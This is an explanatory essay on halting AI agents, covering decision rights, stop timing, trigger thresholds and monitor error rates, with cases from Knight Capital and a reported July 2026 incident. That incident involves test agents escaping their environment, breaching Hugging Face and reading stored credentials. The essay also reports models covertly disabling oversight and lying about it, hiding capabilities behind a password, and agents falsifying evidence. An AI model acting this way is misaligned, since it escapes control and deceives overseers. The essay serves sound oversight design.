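# Who may halt an AI system, how fast, and on what grounds

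## What it means to halt an AI system, and why speed and proportion conflict

Halting an AI system means interrupting all or part of it while it is running. A halt can be as small as holding back one action until a person has reviewed it, or as large as shutting down a model for all its users. Escalators, trains and chemical plants have long had emergency stops and rules about who may use them. AI systems began to need both when companies gave them the means to act.

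### Agents and the companies behind them

For practical purposes, an agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps, with little supervision of the steps in between. An agent that invents a fact can act on it directly, whereas a chatbot misleads a reader, who may not act on it. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) defines an agentic system as one that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. He distinguishes it from a chatbot by its direct access to tools such as code, files, browsers and outside services. The European Union's AI Act does not define agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes this omission as deliberate, since the Act covers AI systems whatever their architecture.

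*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses the example of an office vending machine. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude choose the stock, set the prices and try to make a profit. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. By the end of the month, the machine had lost money. The sums were trivial, but it would have been hard to say which sale should have prompted someone to step in.

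Now imagine an agent with a larger budget. A company lets it pay the company's suppliers: the agent reads the invoices, checks them against the orders and instructs the bank. At least three organisations have a hand in it. The provider is the company that develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the company with bills to pay. A cloud company rents out the servers. (The AI Act also separates the provider of a general model from the provider of a system built on it, though one firm can be both.)

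Model providers generally have more technical expertise, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, while deployers are better placed to understand the setting in which the system works. For example, the provider may know that its model performs poorly on badly scanned documents, but only the deployer knows that a very large bill for road salt is normal in November.

Control is also split, for a technical reason. A model on its own only produces output. Perez explains that if someone asks it to send an email, it outputs a request, and a separate program that holds the email account sends the message. Payments work the same way. That program is conventional software, so revoking its password, closing the account or cutting the connection will stop it whatever the model produces. But the program and the model usually run on different firms' servers, and whoever can stop one may be unable to stop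 the other.

### Why "kill switch" misleads

Much of the public debate is about a "kill switch", an idea that comes from industry. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who says that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but that for AI such a switch is "more of an aspiration than a reality". Perez objects that the phrase makes stopping sound mechanical, when somebody must also have the authority and the evidence to do it. Perez also objects that it suggests a single act that takes a machine from running to not running.

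Perez counts at least six places to intervene in an agent: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server where the program runs, the servers where the model runs, the processors underneath, and the power supply. A halt at any one of them leaves something running. If the provider stops the payment agent's model from producing more output, the program may still carry out payments already ordered. If the deployer cuts off one payment service, the program may retry or find another route. If the cloud company shuts down the program's server, the program can restart elsewhere, and the model keeps answering its other customers. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that would explain the fault, and none of these measures recovers money that has already left the bank.

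*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process in which it takes part. It grants that switching off a model is often a practical and effective safeguard when the model runs on known infrastructure. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that a global one would be almost impossible. The metaphor therefore fits a single system on servers that its owner can find and reach, but it fits less well with each additional company and tool involved.

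Whoever halts an AI system must also choose how much of it to stop. *AI Kill Switches*, written by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes interventions at each level ranging from narrow to broad, such as disconnecting one chip or an entire data centre. Each has an "intervention owner" with the technical ability to carry it out, who need not be the AI's developer. Commercial products already offer such a range. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account.

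### Four questions to ask of any stop

Perez proposes four questions in place of the switch. They apply to any machine, and comparison with an escalator, the simplest case, shows how much harder they are to answer for an agent.

| Question | Escalator | Agent that pays suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| What is it possible to stop? | The whole staircase, at once, with one button | Parts of the agent, at several places; completed payments stay completed |
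| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Provider, deployer and cloud company can each stop a part, and none can stop everything |
| What evidence justifies a stop? | A danger that people can see as it happens | Signs in logs and payment records, which the firms mostly judge for themselves and a capable agent could falsify |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anybody's | That of several firms, with no rule for putting their accounts together |

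The last two questions are easy to confuse. A duplicate invoice is evidence, but the question of whose knowledge counts is about whether the junior clerk who spots it can start a halt or must first persuade a manager who has never seen the system at work. People with the power to act may also lack knowledge. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

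A good answer to one question does little to answer the others. When a US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its users, the company clearly had the technical means, but Perez finds the other three questions in dispute. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, sees unclear authority as the pressing problem for public bodies. In Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, he argues that a system can pass legal review and meet every procurement requirement while nobody in the agency has a clear right to suspend it. He proposes naming someone who can halt the system or narrow its use without first going through complicated internal reviews.

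### Missed stops and false stops

A halting arrangement can fail in two opposite ways. A missed stop occurs when a warranted halt comes too late or not at all. A false stop is a halt that turns out to have been unwarranted.

Even with an escalator, stopping too late and stopping needlessly can both hurt people. Perez recounts the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026. The steps caught him and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. But pressing the button needlessly is also dangerous, because an abrupt stop can injure riders. London's railway byelaws make it an offence to set off an emergency system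 without reasonable cause.

Preventing needless stops tends to make failures to stop more likely, and vice versa. Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicize the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Boston's authority ran a campaign after McCluskey's death to remind people of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. That is encouraging, but it is a single case, and it doesn't show how many needless stops the campaign may have caused.

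AI monitors also make both errors. In its documentation, OpenAI tells developers that its *misalignment monitoring*, an automatic system that can stop an agent's conversation, "can miss issues or flag legitimate activity" and advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions. Anthropic tested its own monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Axios reports that the monitors missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. They caught the other twelve on some runs but not others, so whether those attacks led to a halt would have been partly luck.

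Suppose the payment agent pays out $10,000 a minute, and the company never recovers payments made after the agent goes wrong. Each minute the company fails to stop the faulty agent then costs $10,000. Stopping the agent entirely without cause costs $50,000 in late fees and staff time, as much as five minutes of faulty payments.

A finance director who fears the losses from a fault could have a monitor stop the agent at the first odd invoice. If it does this twice a week when nothing is wrong, the company loses $100,000 a week. A director who is tired of false stops could make the monitor wait for several odd invoices in a row, but if those take twenty minutes to turn up, a real fault costs $200,000 before the agent is stopped. A better monitor would reduce both false stops and delays, but with any given monitor, the director can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

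Vermeer told Hall that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch, even where one would be trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts operations and hurts them competitively. A company in that position will tend not to halt a system when it should, however good its monitor is.

### Speed against proportion

A halt is proportionate if it is no wider, longer or more disruptive than the risk requires. Feldgoise and colleagues offer a practical test, which asks what measure, or combination of measures, will end the incident with the least disruption. To answer, someone has to find out where the problem is coming from, who controls the right measure, how to reach them and how to check that the halt has worked. This takes time, and the agent keeps running in the meantime.

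Suppose an alarm goes off and the deployer investigates for ten minutes while the agent keeps running. The staff may find that nothing is wrong, or that they need only hold outgoing payments while the agent carries on reading invoices, which would cost less than stopping it entirely. At best the investigation saves $50,000, but if the fault is real, the ten-minute delay costs $100,000. If the agent paid out $100 a minute, the delay would cost only $1,000, and the deployer could afford to investigate properly. The conflict between speed and proportion therefore gets worse the faster a system can do damage.

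Automatic control can avoid the conflict between speed and proportion only where its limits can be defined in advance. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) hold that control depends either on such predefined limits or on immediate human judgement. Fuel injector pumps run too quickly for human oversight, so engineers set the limits in advance and have a program enforce them. This works because the engineers can describe every situation in which the limits need to apply. Nobody can do that for an agent with a browser, a bank connection and a stream of invoices from strangers. A rule that acts in a second will sometimes act on a case nobody foresaw, and a person who might have recognised the case will see it only after the money has gone. Requiring a person to approve the automatic decision does not help much if that person has no time to form a view. Manheim and Homewood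 call this a veneer of human oversight.

OpenAI uses a compromise for its own agents. Axios reports that after an alert, its responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This gives them time to investigate but requires a pause if they are still unsure, so it accepts some false stops to avoid missing necessary ones. Pausing by default seems right to me for systems that can do serious harm, but the 30-minute limit can't simply be applied to other systems. For the payment agent, a half-hour delay would lose $300,000, as much as six false stops would cost.

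A deployer can do much of its deliberating before a system is out of control. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies in place "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

### The order of the decisions

Speed comes first because it limits the other choices. A halt that must take effect within five minutes cannot wait for a committee. The time available also limits how much evidence anyone can gather, so the grounds for a halt, meaning the evidence that is enough to act on, come next. That evidence affects how much to stop. A suspicion may justify holding a few payments but not shutting down the agent.

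Once the deployer has settled these matters, it can decide which halts a machine may carry out alone, and then which people, in which companies, may order the others. Governments come next, for cases in which the companies cannot or will not act, and their power to halt needs its own limits. The return to service comes last, but the deployer should decide before the first halt, while no late fees are mounting up, who may let the agent pay suppliers again and what proof they need that the fault is gone.

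## Working out how quickly a system must be stoppable

A halt is fast enough if it takes full effect before the harm becomes unacceptable. Several things have to happen in that time, and their total is what counts:

*detection + checking + decision + sending the order + settling < time to unacceptable harm*

A company with an excellent shutdown command will still break this rule if it needs all morning to notice that something is wrong.

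### The parts of the rule

| Part | Begins with | Ends with | For the agent that pays suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first harmful act | An alert | The first wrong payment goes out; later, a monitor or a clerk flags one |
| Checking | The alert | A view on whether the fault is real | Staff compare the flagged invoices with the orders |
| Decision | That view | An order to halt | Whoever has the decision right says stop |
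| Sending the order | The order | Its arrival everywhere it has to take effect | The order reaches the payment program and the bank |
| Settling | That arrival | A safe state | Payments under way go through or get cancelled, and staff know which |

Executing a halt consists of sending and settling. A system is in a safe state when it does no further harm and leaves no dangerous work half done. An agent that has stopped acting may not be in a safe state. If it sent half a batch of payments without recording which ones, the company may pay some suppliers twice when the agent restarts.

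Detection is the hardest part to measure, because nobody notices the moment the harm begins. A company can work out when it began from its logs afterwards, or it can plant a fake invoice and see how long the monitor takes to flag it. Staff can time the other parts during a drill, provided they really stop something.

Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, advises executives to use a real test to find out how many minutes pass between an alert and the agent stopping. This is good advice but incomplete, because it leaves out the time it takes to detect the problem before the alert.

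The average response time is misleading here. Suppose the person who approves halts answers within two minutes nine times out of ten, but takes 40 minutes the tenth time. The average is under six minutes, but at $10,000 a minute the 40-minute delay costs $400,000. The company should plan for the slow case, which will probably happen on a holiday.

To work out how quickly a system must be stoppable, someone has to decide the largest tolerable loss and divide it by the rate at which the system would cause losses if it were faulty. These losses should include those that fall on people outside the company, which the company is likely to leave out. The calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily, but a single wrong payment of $400,000 does its damage at once, as does deleting a database that has no backup. No stop is fast enough for such acts, so the company has to limit their size or require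 approval before each one.

### Thirty minutes, or three

Suppose the company with the payment agent decides that it could bear a loss of $300,000 from one fault. If the fault loses $10,000 a minute, the company must stop the agent within 30 minutes of the fault starting. If detection takes 10 minutes and execution takes 5, then 15 minutes remain for checking and deciding. In that time, somebody has to see the alert, open the records, judge whether the agent should be stopped, and reach the person who may give the order.

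At $20,000 a minute, the company has 15 minutes in total. Detection and execution take all 15, so it would have to stop the agent without checking anything. At $100,000 a minute, it has 3 minutes, and the ten minutes of detection alone would cost $1 million, so deciding faster would not be enough.

A minute saved at any stage is worth the same, so the company should look for the stage that is easiest to shorten, which is often not the shutdown command. Cutting execution from five minutes to one saves four minutes, while having a monitor check payments every two minutes instead of every ten could save eight.

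### Slowing the system down instead

If a company cannot stop its agent more quickly, it can slow the agent down. Dividing the tolerable loss by the time to stop gives the highest safe rate of loss. If the whole stop takes 60 minutes and the company can bear a loss of $300,000, it must cap payments at $5,000 a minute.

Railways work on the same principle. A driver must go slowly enough to stop before reaching the nearest possible obstacle, so better brakes permit higher speeds. Perez traces the law on this back to 1893, when the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, which act along the train, so that the engineer "can control its speed". Slowing down helps a train more than it helps the agent. Halving a train's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter, because the distance grows with the square of the speed, while halving the agent's payment rate only halves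 the loss.

A cap may cause little disruption. If the company pays out $2 million on an ordinary day, the agent needs 3 hours and 20 minutes at $10,000 a minute, or 6 hours and 40 minutes at $5,000. Suppliers who expect their money within 30 days will not notice the delay. At the end of a quarter, with $20 million to pay, an agent capped at $5,000 a minute would need nearly three days of continuous work, and someone will want to lift the cap. That would be the worst time to lift it unless the company can also stop the agent faster.

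The payment program or the bank has to enforce the cap, so that a faulty agent cannot override it, and the cap has to apply to the total across all payment routes. Otherwise, two accounts capped at $5,000 each would let $10,000 through.

Delaying payments can also limit the loss. Suppose the bank holds every payment for 30 minutes before releasing it, and the company can cancel any payment still on hold. If stopping the system takes 60 minutes, the company loses only the payments from the first 30 minutes, which total $300,000 even at the full $10,000 a minute.

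### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because one of its programs did not stop buying and selling shares. That is roughly $10.2 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, shows how the firm spent those 45 minutes.

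A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after customers had received all their shares, so 212 customer orders resulted in about 4 million trades.

From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened and the harm began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that pointed to the fault. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Even so, senior staff quickly noticed a large volume of positions building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened.

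Knight's staff lacked a quick way to check what was wrong and a rule for deciding when to stop the system. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each one came from. The monitoring tool did not display the limits on each account, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, who tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old fault then appeared on those servers too. The SEC found that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

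The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million through a mistake with test data and stayed in business. At the average rate of loss on 1 August, it had 44 seconds to stop the system before losing that much again. Nobody can diagnose a trading system that quickly, so even a well-drilled team would have acted far too late if it had insisted on understanding the fault first.

Only an automatic limit could have met that deadline. Knight had set a $2 million limit on positions in the account concerned, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they all built up in that account at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about a second. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, and a US rule required brokers to have controls that block orders beyond preset thresholds.

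Some other investors also got worse prices because of Knight's trades, which made up more than a fifth of the volume in 75 stocks and helped move the price of each by over 5%. A tolerable loss set by counting only Knight's own money would therefore have been too high.

### The breach of Hugging Face, July 2026

At Knight, the people who saw the trouble at least owned the program causing it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This timeline combines OpenAI's technical report of 26 August with Hugging Face's own accounts, with times in UTC.

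| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the affected service offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's systems first disclose confidential information to the agents |
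| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action by the agents that Hugging Face later recovers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach, source unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI about activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect the two investigations |
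| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI tools for sorting security signals raised the alarm, and staff then removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with this and added that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. Both claims are true because OpenAI's alert concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure. That alert came almost six days after the last recovered action at Hugging Face.

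Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems but could not halt them, because they were running at OpenAI. They kept running there and turned to OpenAI's internal networks.

OpenAI had much longer than Knight's 44 seconds. After the agents regained internet access, more than three days passed before they got anything from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could have taken two days to stop them and still protected Hugging Face. Raising the alert took eleven and a half days, and beginning to stop the tests took another 5 hours and 34 minutes, so detection accounts for 98% of the time.

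The last few hours still mattered, because at 14:43, two hours and forty minutes after the alert, the agents got into OpenAI's own store of keys and credentials and read 956 entries. The shutdown was also incomplete at first. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down every workload using that family of models, but it then found another, which it shut down on 29 July.

All three of OpenAI's alerts fell on a weekend. The one on 19 July came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. The agents were also busiest inside Hugging Face over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page someone within minutes on any day.

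Some of this timeline rests on OpenAI's account alone. In a letter to the company on 2 September, the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that outside investigators had been allowed to study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excludes the 19 July alert and the response to it. Casar also wrote that OpenAI had let testing continue after both earlier alerts. This is right about 27 June but slightly unfair about 5 July, when OpenAI interrupted the tests for about two days.

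### What OpenAI now promises

OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring, in which AI systems read a model's reasoning and actions, to far more of its research. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts only, responders then have another 30 minutes from when staff receive the page to rule out a false alarm.

The order to pause comes at most an hour after the monitor detects something. On 19 July that would have been 13:03, well before the agents reached the stored keys. For the payment agent, an hour is twice the delay the company can accept, so the company would have to cap payments at $5,000 a minute.

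An agent can do a lot even in the half hour for checking. Hugging Face recovered some 17,600 actions by the intruding agents over about four and a half days, or around 160 an hour. At that rate, the agents would take about 80 more actions while staff decided whether to stop them.

As Goryachev points out, the 30 minutes is a limit on verifying an alert, and as of early September OpenAI had given no figure for the time from the first alert to a stopped agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* has since given part of that time. It describes a central system for tracking and stopping the company's research workloads, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. The system tracks every research workload that runs a model, so one should also be harder to overlook for ten days.

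The 35 seconds run from the decision to halt the model until it stops producing output, and at that point it is not necessarily in a safe state. The figure covers OpenAI's research systems, not the agents that its customers run. As far as is known, OpenAI has still not published a time for the whole sequence.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), published in late September, describes an agent that reached the internet from a training environment. A payment agent that ran for 2.5 hours before it was stopped would lose $1.5 million, and a company that could not stop it faster would have to cap it at $2,000 a minute.

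Because people can be slow to respond, OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if staff do not answer a page within a short time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal. The company told Congress much the same in a reply that Casar's letter dates to 31 August and press reports date to 2 September. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) quotes the company as saying that engineers are developing "automated shutdown capabilities". OpenAI did not send the logs the lawmakers had requested, as The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes. Without those logs, outsiders cannot work out for themselves how long detection took.

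OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, even an hour's delay would have left plenty of time. But the company made this estimate afterwards, when it knew what behaviour to look for, and the next incident may look different.

An early alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test. On 27 June, eleven days before the agents regained internet access, on-call staff received an alert, investigated it and traced it to the right test. They had enough time to stop the test but concluded that there was no reason to.

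## Setting the grounds for a halt

Whether to halt a system as soon as an alarm goes off or check first depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm a false stop or a delay would cause.

### When to halt before checking

Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *h* the harm a real fault does per minute, *t* the number of minutes checking takes, and *C* the total harm a false stop does.

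If the company checks first and the alarm is real, it loses *h × t*. If it halts first and the alarm is false, it loses *C*. The other two outcomes don't affect the choice, because checking a false alarm costs very little and a real fault would have required a halt anyway. Halting first is therefore cheaper on average when

*p × h × t > (1 − p) × C*

which rearranges to

*p > C / (C + h × t)*

The company should halt an agent before checking an alarm if the chance of a real fault is above a threshold. That threshold is the cost of a false stop divided by the sum of that cost and the loss from a faulty agent during the check. A false stop of the agent that pays suppliers costs $50,000. If checking takes 15 minutes and a faulty agent loses $10,000 a minute, the loss during the check is $150,000, so the threshold is 50,000 / 200,000, or 25%. At $100,000 a minute, the loss is $1.5 million and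 the threshold drops to about 3%.

### How often an alarm is real

*p* is easy to overestimate because it can be low even when a monitor seems reliable. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 batches of payments a year, of which 10 are bad, and the monitor catches 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags one good batch in a thousand. With 99,990 good batches, it raises about 100 false alarms a year. Only 9 of its roughly 109 alarms are real, so *p* is about 8%.

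That is below 25% and above 3%, so the company should check first at $10,000 a minute and halt first at $100,000. The yearly costs show how much the choice matters:

| Loss from a faulty agent | Always check first | Always halt first |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 a minute | 9 real alarms × $150,000 = $1.35 million | 100 false stops × $50,000 = $5 million |
| $100,000 a minute | 9 real alarms × $1.5 million = $13.5 million | 100 false stops × $50,000 = $5 million |

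At the higher rate, the cheaper policy still produces about two false stops a week. That is eleven false stops for every justified one, so a manager who looked only at the record of stops would think the monitor was broken.

Faster checking would help more than ignoring the alarms. With *p* at 8%, checking first is cheaper even at $100,000 a minute if the check takes less than about five and a half minutes. But even at $10,000 a minute, the company should halt first if the check would take an hour because the only person who understands the records is asleep.

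A second monitor could also help. If it were as good as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, requiring both to agree would cut false alarms from 100 a year to one every ten years, and the pair would still catch about 8 of the 10 bad batches. But two monitors that read the same misleading invoice will often make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Where the formula needs adjusting

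The formula assumes that checking gives the right answer. A mistaken check can do damage whether the company halts or checks first, because staff who wrongly clear a stopped agent will restart it. But people probably make more mistakes while the company is losing money. Suppose that hurried staff wrongly clear one real fault in four, that unhurried staff clear none, and that each fault they clear costs another $2 million, an ordinary day's payments. Checking first then costs an average of $500,000 more when the alarm is real. At $10,000 a minute, this lowers the threshold from 25% to about 7%, and the company should halt first after all.

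The formula also applies only when harm grows at a steady rate. For a single irreversible act, *h × t* becomes the cost of the act multiplied by the chance that the agent commits it during the check. If the agent has a 50% chance of deleting a $4 million database while staff investigate, the threshold is about 2%.

A delay like the bank's hold on payments avoids this choice. If the delay lasts longer than the check, the check can finish before the action becomes final, so there is no reason to halt first. Perez proposes that the law require such delays for certain irreversible actions, for example by keeping deleted files recoverable, but only where the potential harm justifies them and waiting is not itself dangerous.

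When the size of the harm is unknown, the company should use the average of the possible harms, weighted by their probability, which can be far higher than the most likely figure. If a fault has a 90% chance of costing $10,000 a minute and a 10% chance of costing $1 million a minute, the average is $109,000 a minute. The threshold for a halt is then about 3%, instead of the 25% that the most likely figure would give.

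Some harms, such as deaths, are hard to price. The company can instead calculate how much harm would justify halting before checking. With *p* at 8% and a false stop costing $50,000, checking first makes sense only if a real fault would do less than about $556,000 of harm during the check. Staff may know that the harm could exceed that figure even if they can't estimate it.

The formula should not decide the matter alone, because it minimises the average cost over many alarms, whereas the time rule limits the loss from any one fault, and the company has to satisfy both. The threshold also differs for each kind of halt. If staff hold only the flagged batch, at a cost of perhaps $500, the threshold at $10,000 a minute is 0.3%, so they can hold it on almost any alarm.

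### Five kinds of trigger

A company can estimate *p* beforehand and use the estimate to choose its triggers, because nobody should have to estimate it during an emergency. A trigger is evidence or an event that justifies a halt under a rule fixed in advance.

| Trigger | Example for the agent that pays suppliers | Who or what judges it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured limit | Payments exceed $20,000 in one minute | An instrument | It covers only what someone chose to measure |
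| Forbidden act | The agent edits its own payment records | A program, if the definition is exact | Nobody can list every harmful act |
| Pattern over many steps | The agent accepts larger and larger mismatches between invoices and orders | A monitor or analyst with the whole record | There is no obvious moment to stop |
| Reasonable belief | A clerk sees a payment to a supplier that closed last year | The person who notices | Colleagues may dismiss it |
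| Loss of contact | The monitor receives no records for five minutes | A timer | Ordinary network faults set it off |

Process plants rely heavily on measured limits. As Perez describes, technical standards and operating licences fix the shutdown thresholds in advance, and sensors and valves bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses one. Experts can therefore argue about the right number when nothing is going wrong. But a limit on payments per minute, for example, can be triggered by a busy quarter-end as well as a fault, and a fault that stays just under the limit will not trigger it.

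A forbidden act can justify a halt the first time it happens, because it rarely has an innocent explanation. An agent that pays suppliers never needs to edit its own records, so *p* is high if it does. Interference with monitoring also belongs on the list of forbidden acts. In experiments that Perez reviews, models covertly disabled their oversight mechanisms and denied it when questioned.

Patterns of behaviour are harder to catch than single actions, and they may matter more. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the least common motives for misbehaviour, at about 16%. In Perez's reading, agents more often fail by drifting, taking one sensible-looking step after another until they have done something they shouldn't. A reviewer who looks at each step separately will miss the drift, because each step seems acceptable.

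Drift seems to be detectable. In *SafetyDrift*, a 2026 study that Perez also cites, a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That detection rate is high, but *p* also depends on how rare drift is and how often the monitor raises false alarms. If one task in a thousand drifts and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the rest, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real.

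People notice things that nobody thought to measure, and American law already lets workers in dangerous workplaces act on what they notice. Perez points to *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a worker's right to refuse a task that he reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury, even if he turns out to be wrong. A similar standard would suit the clerk who spots the closed supplier, because a clerk punished for every mistaken report would learn to wait for proof.

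Railways have long treated a missing signal as a sign of danger. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway used small explosive charges on the rails to warn drivers of a stalled train ahead. Under the rule book, a driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Many plants are wired on the same principle, so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state.

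Some researchers want to design the processors that run AI models to stop unless someone regularly renews their authorisation. Perez notes that the scheme's value depends on who decides whether to renew the authorisation and what evidence they use.

Halting an agent whenever its monitor goes silent causes a false stop each time the network fails. If the payment agent's monitor loses its connection once a week, a full halt each time would cost $2.6 million a year. A five-minute grace period would avoid most of that cost if the failures are brief, but a faulty agent could lose up to $50,000 while unmonitored.

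### When the company judges its own trigger

The company that profits from running an AI system usually sets the limits and decides whether a pattern is alarming or a belief reasonable. Perez finds that even laws that set a threshold for stopping often leave the regulated company to decide whether its system has crossed it.

This arrangement is weak even if the company is honest, because the company bears the cost of a false stop but often only part of the harm from a real fault. Suppose a faulty payment agent does $100,000 of damage a minute, four-fifths of it to suppliers and other outsiders. Counting all the harm, the company should halt if the chance that an alarm is real exceeds about 3%, but if it counts only its own share, it will set the threshold at 14%. It would then check first on an alarm with an 8% chance of being real, when it ought to halt.

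The company also controls most of the evidence. AI developers design the tests of their own models, interpret the results and influence how much outsiders may examine. A capable model might distort the evidence as well. Perez describes a demonstration in which researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password.

In its policy on scaling up its models, Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and may also be good at obscuring evidence. In that case, it calls for very high standards of evidence. Perez considers this a poor answer, and the criticism seems right, because a high standard gives little protection if the system under suspicion can falsify what the assessors see.

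Companies can reply that outsiders often don't know enough to judge. A regulator who had never seen the payment agent at work might halt it over November's bill for road salt. Customers who rent a model cannot inspect it, and regulators are only beginning to learn how to evaluate one. Outsiders may also be biased toward halting, since someone who loses nothing from a false stop has a threshold of zero and would halt on every alarm.

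The US government's order of June 2026 shows how hard it is to settle disputes over the grounds for a halt. The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. The government disclosed no specific finding, so outsiders had little evidence for judging who was right.

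When outsiders know too little to decide on a halt, it is better to give them access than to leave the decision with the company. Airlines don't build their aircraft, but they employ their own engineers and monitor their own flight data, and independent investigators can examine what went wrong. Perez would give deployers the provider's testing documents and have them report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time. If a deployer presented credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

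Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and the right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily committed to this. It would address the lack of knowledge, but it would not give evaluators the power to halt a system.

### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medicine has a well-tested way to separate those who judge the evidence from those who profit from the result. The sponsor of a clinical trial, often the drug's maker, appoints a monitoring board to examine the results as they come in. The board has three to nine outside experts, including doctors, statisticians and an ethicist, and typically meets once or twice a year, according to *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of University of Washington lecture slides. WCG's *DMC Best Practices* (2022) notes that in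 trials that conceal who is receiving the drug, the board is often the only committee that can see this information.

The board recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor decides. Sponsors almost always follow the recommendation, and one that refused would be overruling the only outsiders who had seen the data.

A trial's data monitoring board is not fully separate from the sponsor, because the sponsor sets it up. The law usually does not require a board. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration requires one only for emergency research in which patients have not given informed consent.

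Boards normally use stopping boundaries set before the results arrive, because each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false positive. If a drug does nothing, a test with a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect on a single look has a 14.2% chance of doing so at least once in five evenly spaced looks, and a 24.8% chance in twenty. The payment agent's monitor has the same problem on a larger scale, since it looks 100,000 times a year.

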